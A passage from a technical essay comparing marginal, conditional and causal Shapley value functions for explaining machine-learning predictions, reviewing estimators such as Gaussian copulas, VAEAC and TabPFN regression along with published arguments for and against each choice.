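A fixed bandwidth shows how quickly the data run out. Take 2,000 rows of independent standard normal features and a case exactly at the mean, where the data are densest. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a weight of 1 for an exact match, the expected total weight of all the rows is

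| Features conditioned on | Total weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 199 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 |

With five conditioning features, the whole data set carries about as much weight as one exact match. Away from the mean it carries less.

### Assuming a distribution

The alternative is to assume a shape for the joint distribution. The Gaussian method treats the features as jointly normal and estimates their means and covariances from the training data. The unknown features then have a normal conditional distribution with mean

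$$\mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\, \Sigma_{SS}^{-1} (x_S - \mu_S) ,$$

where the subscripts pick out the rows and columns of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. With two standard normal features, this is the familiar $0.7x_1$. The method draws values from the conditional distribution and averages the model's predictions over them.

Fitting a multivariate normal distribution to the features works for large coalitions because every row is used to estimate the same few parameters. Ten features have ten means and 55 variances and covariances, and the conditional distribution for any of the 1,022 coalitions follows from those 65 numbers. But if the features are not jointly normal, the estimate can be biased however many rows there are.

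A Gaussian copula relaxes the assumption that the features are jointly normal. It converts each feature to a normal scale through its ranks, applies the Gaussian method there, and converts the draws back to the original scale. This allows for skewed features, but still assumes that the dependence between features is that of a multivariate normal distribution.

Aas and colleagues found that the empirical method worked very well when conditioning on a few features, while the Gaussian and copula methods were better for larger coalitions. They therefore also proposed combining them, using the empirical method's distance weights for coalitions of up to three features and a Gaussian or copula distribution for larger ones.

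In their simplest experiment, the outcome was the sum of three normal features plus a little noise, and every pair of features had the same correlation, which they varied from 0 to 0.98. They fitted a linear regression to 2,000 rows, explained 100 new cases, and repeated this ten times. The original Kernel SHAP did well with independent features, but all the other methods were closer to the true conditional Shapley values once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The Gaussian method was generally the best, as expected with normal features, and choosing $\sigma$ by the criterion was better than fixing it at 0.1.

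The possible gain depended on the correlation. For this model, the marginal and conditional attributions differ on average by about 0.05 at a correlation of 0.05, 0.31 at 0.5 and 0.11 at 0.98. The difference shrinks at high correlation because it is proportional to the gap between a feature and the average of the other two, which is small when the features are nearly identical. "Error" in such experiments means distance from the conditional Shapley values, so it is not evidence against Kernel SHAP for an analyst who wants the marginal ones.

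### Generating values or fitting a regression

Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, compared these estimators with two further families.

Generative methods learn to produce plausible values of the unknown features without assuming a particular distribution. One method fits a decision tree for each coalition, splitting the data on the known features so that the unknown ones are similarly distributed within each leaf. It then draws rows from the leaf that contains the case. Another method, VAEAC, trains a single neural network for all coalitions by hiding random sets of features and having the network reconstruct them. Both methods can handle categorical features.

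Regression methods estimate the conditional expectation directly, without generating values for the unknown features. This expectation is the best least-squares prediction of $f(X)$ from the features in $S$, so we can compute the model's prediction for every training row and fit a second model that predicts these numbers from the known features alone. In the house example, we would regress the predicted prices on living area to get $v$ for area. Like the observed-row estimate, this uses only predictions for real cases, so the model being explained never has to extrapolate.

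Separate regression fits one such model for every coalition. Surrogate regression fits a single model for all coalitions, setting the unknown features to zero and adding columns that mark which ones are unknown. Its training data contain a copy of each row for each coalition, so 1,000 rows become 254,000 with eight features and more than 65 million with 16.

Olsen and colleagues found that methods that assume a distribution were generally the most accurate when the assumption was nearly correct. For data with an unknown distribution, they recommend either a generative method or a regression model similar in form to the model being explained. The second recommendation makes sense because much of the shape of $v(S)$ comes from $f$. For example, a smooth regression will miss some of the jumps in a random forest's predictions. Regression methods are often slow to train but quick to explain each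 case, while methods that average over drawn values are usually quicker to train but slower to explain each case.

### A pre-trained model for every coalition

Separate regression was too slow to use with large neural networks, because each coalition required its own training run. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoided these training runs by using TabPFN, a neural network already trained on more than 100 million synthetic data sets. TabPFN takes a table of training rows and a set of new rows as input and returns predictions for the new rows without further training. For each coalition $S$, they gave it the columns in $S$ and the predictions of the model being explained.

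Olsen and Christensen simulated eight normal features whose correlations weakened with the distance between them in the list. They set the correlation between adjacent features to values from 0 to 0.9. The model was a sum of smooth curves with two interactions, fitted to 1,000 rows. TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods and beat the generative ones at adjacent correlations of 0.5 and 0.9. Methods that assumed a normal or nearly normal distribution were even more accurate, but they had the advantage that the features were normal. Their accuracy fell notably when the features had a skewed distribution instead.

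TabPFN normally averages eight predictions from slightly altered inputs. Using only one was almost as accurate in the simulation and cut the total running time from 210 to 64 seconds.

The true Shapley values are unknown for real data, so Olsen and Christensen computed the squared difference between each test case's prediction and the estimate of $v(S)$, and averaged it over all test cases and coalitions. As in the cross-validation of $k$, this score is the estimator's squared error plus an unavoidable spread, so a lower score indicates a better estimate of $v(S)$.

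| Data set | Model explained | Average correlation | Marginal sampling | VAEAC | Separate linear regressions | Separate random forests | Separate TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (7 features) | Smooth regression | 0.89 | 8.679 | 1.182 | 1.684 | 1.239 | 1.135 |
| Diabetes (10) | Linear method | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.143 | 0.125 |
| Wine (11) | Random forest | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.093 | 0.146 | 0.071 | 0.144 |
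| Adult (14) | Boosted trees | 0.06 | 0.041 | 0.027 | 0.043 | 0.027 | 0.029 |

The TabPFN column shows version 2 with eight averaged predictions. On the abalone data, where the features are strongly correlated, every conditional method in the table was far better than marginal sampling, and the differences between the conditional methods were small by comparison. When an eighth feature, which is categorical, was included, the best TabPFN version improved on VAEAC by about 3 per cent. It took four minutes, compared with roughly 12 hours for VAEAC, although the two ran on different hardware.

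The diabetes and wine results support the advice to match the form of the model. For a linear model, separate linear regressions did almost as well as TabPFN and took 2 seconds instead of 12 minutes. For a random forest, separate random forests had half TabPFN's score.

On the wine data, TabPFN's scores ranged from 0.129 to 0.145 across versions, and marginal sampling, which ignores dependence, also scored 0.145. The paper's abstract describes TabPFN as "only marginally worse" than the best method where it does not win, which is not true of these data. The description is more accurate for the Adult data, where TabPFN came close to the tree-based regressions and took three days instead of 35.

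The score also gives every coalition the same weight, whereas the Shapley formula divides the total weight equally among coalition sizes. With 11 features, coalitions of five or six make up 45 per cent of the score but have a much smaller weight in the attributions. Two methods with similar scores could therefore produce Shapley values of different accuracy, though the score and the true error were strongly correlated in simulations.

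Using TabPFN as a single surrogate for all coalitions worked less well. Marking the unknown features as missing gave poor results, probably because whole columns of missing values were rare in its training data. Giving it examples of each pattern of missing features helped, but Olsen and Christensen limited the input to 50,000 rows, which is about three examples per coalition with 14 features.

### Confidence intervals for conditional importance

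All these methods return estimates without a margin of error. Gnasso proposes a confidence interval for an average over the data. There, the value of a coalition $S$ is minus the mean squared difference between the prediction and $v(S)$. It rises from minus the variance of the predictions, when no features are known, to zero, when all are known. The mean squared difference is the variance left unexplained, so a feature's importance is its Shapley effect multiplied by the variance of the predictions.

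The method fits a Gaussian copula and draws 20 sets of values for the unknown features. To estimate the unexplained variance, Gnasso splits the draws into two groups of ten, computes the difference between the prediction and each group's average, and multiplies the two differences. The noise in the two averages is independent, so it cancels on average. Squaring the difference between the prediction and the average of all 20 draws would overestimate the variance, because the square includes the noise in that average. Pick-and-Freeze avoids the same bias by multiplying two predictions.

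To save time, the method averages a feature's contribution over 30 random orders of adding the features instead of over all coalitions. The standard error is the standard deviation of the feature's contributions across rows, divided by the square root of the number of rows.

With 500 rows of five independent normal features and a linear model, the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true importance in 91 to 96 per cent of 100 simulations. When two of the features were correlated at 0.9, coverage for those two fell to 73 and 68 per cent. In a further experiment at that correlation, coverage for the first feature fell as the number of rows increased, from 76 per cent with 500 rows to 62 per cent with 1,000 and 46 per cent with 2,000.

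Gnasso attributes this to near-collinearity, which makes the conditional distribution hard to estimate precisely enough for the theory to apply. A simpler explanation is the random orders. The model in this experiment is $2x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ correlated. The contribution of $x_1$ is $(2 + 0.9)^2 = 8.41$ in orders where it comes before $x_2$ and only 0.76 where it comes after. The true importance is the average, 4.585, but 30 random orders rarely split evenly between the two cases.

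Suppose that all rows in a fold share the same 30 orders, as the paper's formula suggests. The method works through the data in three folds, so this makes 90 orders in total. The uneven split then adds a standard deviation of $3.83/\sqrt{90} \approx 0.40$ to the estimate. More rows do not reduce it, and the standard error leaves it out. Combining it with the reported standard errors predicts the results closely:

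| Rows | Standard error | Actual standard deviation | Predicted | Actual coverage | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 76% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 62% | 63% |
| 2,000 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 46% | 51% |

If this explanation is right, drawing new orders for each row or, with only five features, using all 32 coalitions would fix the problem. Gnasso recommends using about as many orders as rows to make this error negligible, but the experiments use 30. Using more than 30 gave no benefit in a sensitivity test, but the features in that test were independent. In a linear model with independent features, a feature contributes the same amount in every order, so the test could not have revealed the problem.

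A wrong copula also reduces coverage. A Gaussian copula cannot reproduce dependence that is strongest at low values. When two features were dependent in this way, their intervals covered the true values in 80 and 88 per cent of simulations.

Gnasso applied the method to gradient-boosting models of concrete strength and Californian house prices. All eight features in each data set were statistically significant, even after correcting for multiple tests. A feature can be significant even if the model does not use it. In a simulation with $f = 2x_1 + x_3$ and an unused feature $x_2$ correlated at 0.8 with $x_1$, the interval for $x_2$ excluded zero in all 60 runs. This was correct, because the true conditional importance of $x_2$ was 1.28.

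## The arguments for each value function

Better estimators approximate the conditional Shapley values more accurately, but their accuracy is not evidence that those are the values we want. Researchers also disagree about which version is standard. Olsen and Christensen write that the conditional version "has become standard", although widely used software computes the marginal one. Defenders of the marginal value function base their arguments on how the model works, while defenders of the conditional one base theirs on the inputs the model will receive and the information each feature carries.

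### An unused feature should receive nothing

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) starts from a requirement called Dummy, under which a feature must receive zero attribution if changing it never changes the model's output. Marginal attributions always satisfy Dummy, because swapping the value of an unused feature leaves every prediction unchanged. Conditional attributions can violate it, as the earlier calculation for $f = x_1$ showed.

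Sundararajan and Najmi's own example is more extreme. Let $f = x_2^2$, and suppose that about half of all cases have the values $(1, 1)$, about half have $(1, 2)$, and a tiny fraction have $(5, 5)$. At $(5, 5)$ the prediction is 25, compared with an average of about 2.5. Anyone who learns that $x_1 = 5$ can infer that $x_2 = 5$, so each feature alone gives a coalition value of 25. The two features therefore share the difference of 22.5 equally, although the model ignores $x_1$. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that a company might remove a forbidden feature from its model and a fairness reviewer might still conclude from the attributions that the model responds to it.

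Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing in a linear model of diabetes progression, fitted to data on 442 patients. The model used three of the ten features, but the other seven also received nonzero conditional attributions. This result is partly an estimation failure, because they averaged over training rows that match the case exactly. If each of a patient's values is unique in the data, only that patient's own row matches, and all ten features receive equal shares whatever the model does. Accepting near matches changed the attributions, which then depended on how near a match had to be. But a better estimator does not remove the credit for unused features. The conditional attributions for body mass index in the health survey came from a fitted normal distribution and were also nonzero.

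A feature's conditional attribution can also fall when raising the feature increases the prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi take $f = 100x_1 + x_2$ and three equally common cases, $(1, 1)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 raises the prediction by 1, but the conditional attribution of $x_2$ is $+16.1$ at $(1, 0)$ and $-7.9$ at $(1, 1)$. The only case with $x_2 = 0$ has $x_1 = 1$, so learning that $x_2$ is zero raises the expected prediction from 67 to 100. A reader who took the attributions for effects would wrongly conclude that raising $x_2$ lowers the prediction. The marginal attributions are $-0.67$ at $(1, 0)$ and $+0.33$ at $(1, 1)$, and their difference of 1 matches the effect of $x_2$.

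Shapley's null-player axiom applies to the game $v$, not to the model, so it does not by itself require that a feature the model ignores receive zero. Defenders of the conditional version can therefore reject this additional requirement, known as dummy. Chen, Janizek and colleagues reject it for scientific discovery, where they care more about the process behind the data than about any one model. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) weakens it, so that a feature must receive zero only if neither the model nor the density of the data varies with it.

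Dummy rules out the conditional value function but does not single out the marginal one. Sundararajan and Najmi propose replacing missing features with one fixed baseline, and they prove that only this method satisfies a list of requirements that includes Dummy. The marginal version averages such attributions over baselines drawn from the data. It also satisfies Dummy, but so would an average over any other set of baselines.

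### Setting an input is an intervention

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a causal reason for choosing the marginal distribution. Their argument has three premises:

1. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what outside the computer.
2. To measure an input's contribution, we should ask what happens when someone sets that input to a given value.
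3. Setting some inputs by hand breaks their dependence on the remaining inputs, which keep their usual joint distribution.

It follows that the expected output after setting the inputs in $S$ is the marginal value function:

$$E\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] = v_{\text{marg}}(S) .$$

The $do$ notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and distinguishes setting a value from observing it. If we observe that a house is large, we should expect it to have more rooms, but typing a large area into the pricing program does not change the number of rooms on the form.

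Janzing and colleagues use separate variables for a real property, such as the area of a house, and the number entered into the model. They intervene only on the number, so the calculation doesn't require knowing how the real properties influence one another. It is valid even if the outcome causes the features, as when a model predicts a disease from its symptoms.

They concluded that SHAP's stated definition was wrong, but that its shortcut of treating features as independent gave the right quantity. They wrote partly to discourage others from following Aas and colleagues in trying to "improve" the package with better conditional estimates.

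They also ran experiments, but these cannot support the conclusion because they measure only how close each method comes to a target chosen in advance. They simulated linear models with three and ten normal features, and fitted others to smartphone sensor data. They then scored both kinds of attribution by their distance from $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. For a linear model this is the marginal Shapley value, so the marginal method could miss it only through sampling error. Aas and colleagues had likewise scored every method by its distance from the target they had chosen, the conditional values.

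### From the input to the world

The first and third premises are hard to dispute, since a program's output depends on its inputs and we can set each of them separately. The second premise is a choice about which question to ask, and for some purposes it is exactly the right question. Suppose a clerk types 150 square metres into the pricing program instead of 50. The program's formula is $100 + x_1 + 20x_2$, so the error raises the predicted price by 100 thousand euros. A broken sensor or a false entry on a loan application likewise changes one number without changing the others.

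If an owner builds an extension that adds 100 square metres and two rooms, the predicted price rises by 140. The marginal calculation would leave out the effect of the added rooms. The conditional averages differ by 148 between the two sizes, but they compare existing small houses with existing large ones, so they do not give the effect of building either. To predict that effect, we would need to know how many rooms an extension adds.

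Setting an input therefore shows what would happen in the world only if the real change would leave the other features as they are. Sarpong and Commey note more generally that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state. Janzing and colleagues say explicitly that their causal relations are those between the program's inputs and its output. It would be a mistake to tell a rejected applicant that earning more would have the effect the attribution suggests, because earning more might also mean changing jobs or working longer hours.

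### Predictions at impossible inputs

When features are dependent, the marginal value function, like partial dependence, relies on the model's predictions at rare or impossible combinations of feature values. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) consider this the clearest reason to avoid marginal attributions. They add that any two models that make the same predictions on all real data should have the same explanation.

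Take the simplest case, in which $x_2$ is always an exact copy of $x_1$. Every function of the form

$$f_c(x_1, x_2) = (1 - c)\,x_1 + c\,x_2$$

then gives the same prediction for every possible case, whatever the number $c$. If both features have a mean of zero, the marginal attributions at $(1, 1)$ are $1 - c$ and $c$. For $c = 10$ they are $-9$ and $10$. The conditional attributions are one half each for every $c$. Frye and colleagues show that the same freedom exists whenever the features satisfy an exact constraint, since one can add any multiple of the constraint to a model without changing its predictions on real data.

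The constraint also lets a modeller remove a sensitive feature from the formula without changing anyone's prediction. For example, if other features determine a person's sex exactly, the modeller can replace sex with an expression in those features, and the marginal attribution of sex becomes zero.

Frye and colleagues tested an approximate version on US census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, then produced a second network by training it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5 per cent of the data. Averaged over the data, the marginal attribution of sex was zero for the second network, while the conditional attributions were similar for both. More generally, because the marginal value function uses predictions for inputs unlike the data, someone can manipulate those predictions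 to change an explanation while leaving predictions for real cases almost unchanged.

Defenders of the marginal value function can reply that the two networks compute different functions. In the second network, changing the entry for sex no longer changes the output, and the marginal attribution correctly reflects this. Two models that agree only because certain features move together may also disagree once those features stop moving together, for example when a bank enters a new market. Conditional attributions calculated from today's data do not reveal this risk. Whether an explanation should ignore a model's behaviour away from the data therefore depends on whether the model will ever be used there.

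Another experiment by Frye and colleagues supports the conditional value function on a task where they knew the right answer. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features. In 99 per cent of the cases, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a method for detecting unusual cases, identified these outliers with perfect accuracy. They are outliers because their first five features break the usual pattern, so Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong if those five did not receive the five largest attributions. A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. The conditional error rate was far lower at every noise level.

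The marginal calculation went wrong because it compares an outlier with a population that is itself full of artificial outliers, and this would happen even if the model were correct everywhere. Suppose we know features 6 to 20 of an outlier and take the first five from a random row. Half the rows are readings of the opposite hidden value, so half of the combined cases really are outliers, and the forest should flag them. Frye and colleagues attribute the error to the model's uncontrolled behaviour away from the data, but the forest's predictions there may have been correct.

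The same holds for another objection from Frye and colleagues. They averaged the attributions to the predicted probability of each person's true outcome, which gives each feature a share of the model's accuracy. In one example, the features resembled disease severity and treatment intensity, and the outcome resembled death. Sicker patients received more treatment and died more often, but at equal severity treatment slightly lowered the risk. The marginal method gave treatment a negative share, as though including it made the model less accurate. Frye and colleagues attribute this to giving too much weight to rare combinations. But an additive model would also produce a negative share, because treatment lowers the risk at fixed severity but is associated with more deaths overall. The marginal method describes the effect at fixed severity correctly, but its average is not a sensible measure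 of how much treatment contributes to accuracy.

### The information a feature carries

Aas and colleagues choose the conditional value function because they think $v(S)$ should stand for the prediction when we know only the features in $S$. The best guess at that prediction, measured by expected squared error, is its conditional expectation. That is a mathematical fact, so the argument depends on treating a missing feature as unknown. Janzing and colleagues instead treat the known features as inputs that someone has set, which is equally consistent with the Shapley formula, and the same reasoning then leads to the marginal average.

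Under the "unknown" reading, conditional attributions describe the data as well as the model. Frye and colleagues show that if a classifier gives the true probability of an outcome $y$ for every combination of features, then

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = p(y \mid x_S) ,$$

which is the best possible prediction from the features in $S$. A feature receives credit for improving that prediction, alone or together with others. The suppressor variable from earlier would therefore still receive credit, although by itself it carries no information about the outcome.

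They checked this on a survey of drug use, with a random forest that used ten yes-or-no features to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 coalitions and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the average conditional attributions of the original forest, while the marginal attributions differed. Tree SHAP's path-dependent option gave attributions roughly similar to the marginal ones.

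Conditional attributions, like the M-plot of an accurate model, reveal little about the particular model. Two accurate models get nearly the same conditional attributions even if one ignores a feature that the other relies on. This is a drawback for someone choosing between the two models, though it may suit someone who wants to know what the data contain.

The two aims conflict most over indirect influence. A lender might leave race out of its model but use the applicant's neighbourhood, which in a segregated city carries much of the same information. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes how writers disagree about such cases. Adler and colleagues, who audit models for indirect influence, hold that a feature's influence includes what can be inferred about it from the other features, so race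 should receive credit. Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical to credit a feature that has no effect on the output.

The disagreement largely disappears once we specify the question, as it did with the two plots of age in a credit model. An audit for indirect influence tests whether the model's outputs carry information about race, while an audit of the mechanism tests whether the program responds to the entry for race. The marginal attribution measures only the program's response to that entry, so a value of zero does not rule out that the lender discriminates through neighbourhood.

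A nonzero conditional attribution does not prove that the lender discriminates either. It can appear whenever race correlates with something the model uses, whether that is a stand-in for race or a legitimate measure of the ability to repay. The lender can check whether groups receive different predictions by comparing each group's average prediction, which is the conditional value of race on its own. Chen and colleagues likewise see conditional attributions as a tool for finding hidden bias, but note that a simple correlation analysis can also be used to look for stand-ins.

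### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right value function depends on whether the explanation should be true to the model, which calls for marginal attributions, or true to the data, which calls for conditional ones. They illustrate each case with an experiment.

For the model side, one experiment trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending website, to predict which borrowers would default. Each applicant's features were ranked by attribution and replaced in that order with their average values, one at a time, up to ten features. A good explanation should rank first the features whose replacement most reduces the predicted risk. Replacing features in the marginal order reduced it far more than replacing them in the conditional order.

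This result follows almost directly from the set-up. Logistic regression is linear in the log odds, which the experiment used to measure risk. Moving a feature to its mean lowers the log odds by exactly $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, which is the marginal attribution. Replacing the features in order of that quantity, largest first, therefore gives the greatest possible total reduction after any number of replacements. The experiment shows that the difference is large on real data, but not that applicants could use the advice. Few people can change one entry in their financial record without affecting the others, and they cannot change some entries, such as age, at all.

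To support the conditional value function, Chen and colleagues used measurements of gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew the true causes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions, once for each value function. At each position in the ranked list, more of the 40 genes had appeared in the conditional ranking than in the marginal one.

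The reason is that the lasso tends to keep one of several correlated genes and drop the rest, and the one it keeps may not be the cause. The marginal attribution of a dropped gene is zero. Under the conditional value function, a dropped gene with a correlation of 0.95 to the kept gene would have attributions 84 per cent as large as the kept gene's on average, if both are normal and the model contains no other correlated genes. A true cause that the lasso dropped therefore stays near the top of the list. But an irrelevant gene with the same correlation to a true cause that the lasso kept would also get 84 per cent. The conditional value function is therefore useful when the researcher plans further tests on a list of candidates and would rather include some false ones than miss a real one.

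Chen and colleagues also improved the ranking without conditional attributions by replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a regression with an additional penalty that spreads the coefficients across correlated features. They found more of the true genes with marginal attributions this way, and consider it about as effective as combining the lasso with conditional attributions. Fitting and tuning the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, even with a sample of 1,000 terms in place of the full sum over coalitions. For a researcher interested in the data, changing the model may therefore be more practical than changing the value function.

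This evidence is narrower than the general conclusion because both experiments used linear models, for which the marginal value function involves no harmful extrapolation. With a random forest or a neural network, the marginal attributions would also depend on predictions in regions without data, so an attribution that is "true to the model" could reflect the model's predictions for inputs that no applicant will have.

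### The case against both

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22": either value function creates serious problems for anyone who wants to measure importance.

Their main objection to the conditional version is that the result depends on which features the analyst counts as players, as the health survey illustrated. If a data set contains features $A$ and $B$, and we add a third, $C$, that is an exact copy of $B$, then knowing both $B$ and $C$ is no better than knowing either one. Ana and Ben's company can show how this affects the shares. It earns 40 with Ana alone, 20 with Ben alone and 100 with both. Now suppose Ben has a twin, Carl, who can replace him but adds nothing when Ben is already there.

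| | Ana | Ben | Carl | Ben and Carl together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Carl | 60 | 40 | – | 40 |
| With Carl | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |

Together the twins receive less than Ben did alone, and Ana receives more, because someone who can do Ben's work is now more likely to arrive before her, and she adds 80 in that case instead of 40. In a conditional analysis this happens even if the model never uses the copy. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore produce different figures because one of them listed an additional feature. Marginal attributions avoid this particular problem, since an unused copy receives zero and leaves the other shares unchanged.

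The list of players also explains why Sundararajan and Najmi found that the conditional attributions for a sum of two models did not equal the sum of the attributions for each. In their example, each model's only player was the feature it used, while the combined model had both features as players. If both features are players throughout, $f = x_2^2$ gives them 11.25 each at $(5, 5)$ and $f = x_1$ gives them 2 each. The combined model gives them 13.25 each, which equals the sum.

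Kumar and colleagues repeat the objection that the marginal version uses impossible inputs, and give an example where more data would not help. Analysts often add a feature calculated from others, such as $x_3 = x_1x_2$. Whenever the coalition contains $x_1$ and $x_2$ but not $x_3$, the marginal calculation takes the value of $x_3$ from another row. That value almost never equals the product of the coalition's $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the calculation evaluates the model on a kind of input that was absent from its training data.

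They also object to both value functions. Shapley's additivity axiom suits additive models, where it leads to the familiar coefficients, but they doubt that it is meaningful for other models. Let $f = x_1x_2$, with independent features that each have a mean of zero. Both value functions are then zero unless both features are known, so each feature always receives half the prediction. At $(10, 0.1)$ the prediction is 1 and each feature receives 0.5. The equal split is defensible, because returning either feature to its mean would reduce the product to zero. But it would not help someone who wants to raise the output, because adding 1 to the second feature raises the product by 10, while adding 1 to the first raises it by only 0.1.

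An attribution can mislead as advice even when the model has only one feature. Kumar and colleagues take $f(x) = 2 - (x - 1)^2$ with a standard normal $x$. A person with $x = 1$ has a score of 2 and the average score is 0, so the feature receives $+2$. They might try to raise $x$ further because it is above average and increased their score. But 2 is the highest possible score, and any change in $x$ would lower it.

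They also cite two studies of how people use these numbers. In one, many data scientists misunderstood the output of the SHAP package but still used it to judge whether a model was ready to deploy. In the other, the researchers found no evidence that SHAP helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Both studies concern Shapley explanations in general, so they do not favour either value function.

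Chen and colleagues reply that the two methods serve two legitimate purposes, and that needing both is not a flaw in the Shapley value. This addresses the choice between marginal and conditional averages, but not the objections about additivity and advice, which would remain even if all features were independent. Kumar and colleagues accept Shapley values in narrow settings with a clear interpretation, such as measuring the effect of a typing error in an additive model or the features' shares of the accuracy of a well-fitted classifier.

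### Rozenfeld's causal analysis

In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) rejects the idea that the choice of value function depends on the purpose. He extends the argument of Janzing and colleagues to the conditional value function and concludes that analysts should not use it when features are correlated.

His proof concerns two features. If $x_1$ influences $x_2$, a causal version of the Shapley value considers only the order in which $x_1$ comes first. It gives $x_1$ the amount $v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)$, including whatever it contributes through $x_2$, and gives $x_2$ the rest. If $x_2$ influences $x_1$, the order is reversed. The ordinary conditional attribution is the average of the two. In the earlier example, $f = 1 + x_1 - 2x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$ with a correlation of 0.7, the figures are:

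| Assumption | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ influences $x_2$ | $-0.4$ | $-0.6$ |
| $x_2$ influences $x_1$ | $0.3$ | $-1.3$ |
| Average (conditional Shapley value) | $-0.05$ | $-0.95$ |

Rozenfeld infers that the conditional method assumes any two correlated features influence each other. He considers that this violates the principle that correlation is not causation. The correlation might come from a common cause, in which case neither feature influences the other. He states that the conclusion holds for any number of features but demonstrates it only for two.

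The algebra is correct, but the inference also assumes that every attribution is a claim about causes. Rozenfeld accepts this premise and writes that explainability is ultimately about causality. Aas and colleagues do not need it. When they calculate $v(\{1\})$, they ask what someone who knew only $x_1$ should expect the model to predict, and the answer is the same whichever way the influence runs. The table then averages over the two orders in which someone could learn the facts. Rozenfeld's analysis is a good reason not to read $-0.05$ as the effect of $x_1$, but it does not show that the number is wrong as a summary of information.

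He regards the problems of the marginal approach as less serious because they are practical. They arise from sparse data or from models that extrapolate poorly, and he expects that analysts can often fix them at least partly. That is plausible for rare combinations of feature values, where more data or a better model could help, but much less so for impossible ones, such as his own example of someone under 16 with a driving licence. No data set will contain an outcome for such a person, so models that fit the data equally well can differ without limit in their predictions for that person, and therefore in their marginal attributions.

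## Value functions that use causal or density information

The marginal value function ignores the dependence between features, and the conditional one uses it regardless of its cause. Some proposed alternatives add knowledge about which features influence which, while others keep the marginal average but leave out rare or impossible inputs.

### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define the value of a coalition as the expected prediction after someone changes its features in the real world:

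$$v_{\text{causal}}(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] .$$

Janzing and colleagues used the same expression, but their intervention changes only the numbers entered into the program, so the other inputs keep their marginal distribution. In the version by Heskes and colleagues, an intervention can also change other inputs, as when enlarging a house adds rooms. Their calculation therefore needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects.

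Take the linear example again, $f = 1 + x_1 - 2x_2$ with a correlation of 0.7, at the point $(1, 1)$. Suppose that $x_1$ causes $x_2$ and that they have no hidden common cause. Setting $x_1$ to 1 raises the expected $x_2$ to 0.7, so $v(\{1\}) = 1 + 1 - 1.4 = 0.6$. Setting $x_2$ to 1 does nothing to its cause, whose mean stays at 0, so $v(\{2\}) = 1 + 0 - 2 = -1$. The first value is the conditional one and the second is the marginal one. The attributions are

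$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12[(0.6 - 1) + (0 + 1)] = 0.3, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12[(-1 - 1) + (0 - 0.6)] = -1.3 .$$

| Value function | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2 | $-1$ | 1 | $-2$ |
| Conditional | 0.6 | $-0.3$ | $-0.05$ | $-0.95$ |
| Causal, $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 0.6 | $-1$ | 0.3 | $-1.3$ |

(The causal attributions equal those in Rozenfeld's analysis for influence in the opposite direction, but only because $x_1 = x_2$ at this point.)

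The causal calculation removes the credit that $x_2$ received only because its value predicts a high $x_1$, but still counts the effect of $x_1$ through $x_2$. Heskes and colleagues also split each attribution into a direct part, from changing the feature's own value in $f$, and an indirect part, from the resulting shift in the unknown features. For $x_1$ the direct part is 1, the same as its marginal attribution. The indirect part is $-0.7$, half of $-1.4$, because $x_2$ can still change in response to $x_1$ in only one of the two orders.

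The attributions depend on the causal graph, even for the same model and data. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, the attributions are 0.65 and $-1.65$. If a common cause produces the whole correlation, changing one feature does not affect the other, so the attributions are the marginal ones. If the two features influence each other, Heskes and colleagues use the conditional distribution.

With a causal value function, a feature that the model ignores can receive credit only if it influences a feature that the model uses, whereas with the conditional value function any correlation with a used feature is enough. Both conflict with the requirement that unused features receive zero credit.

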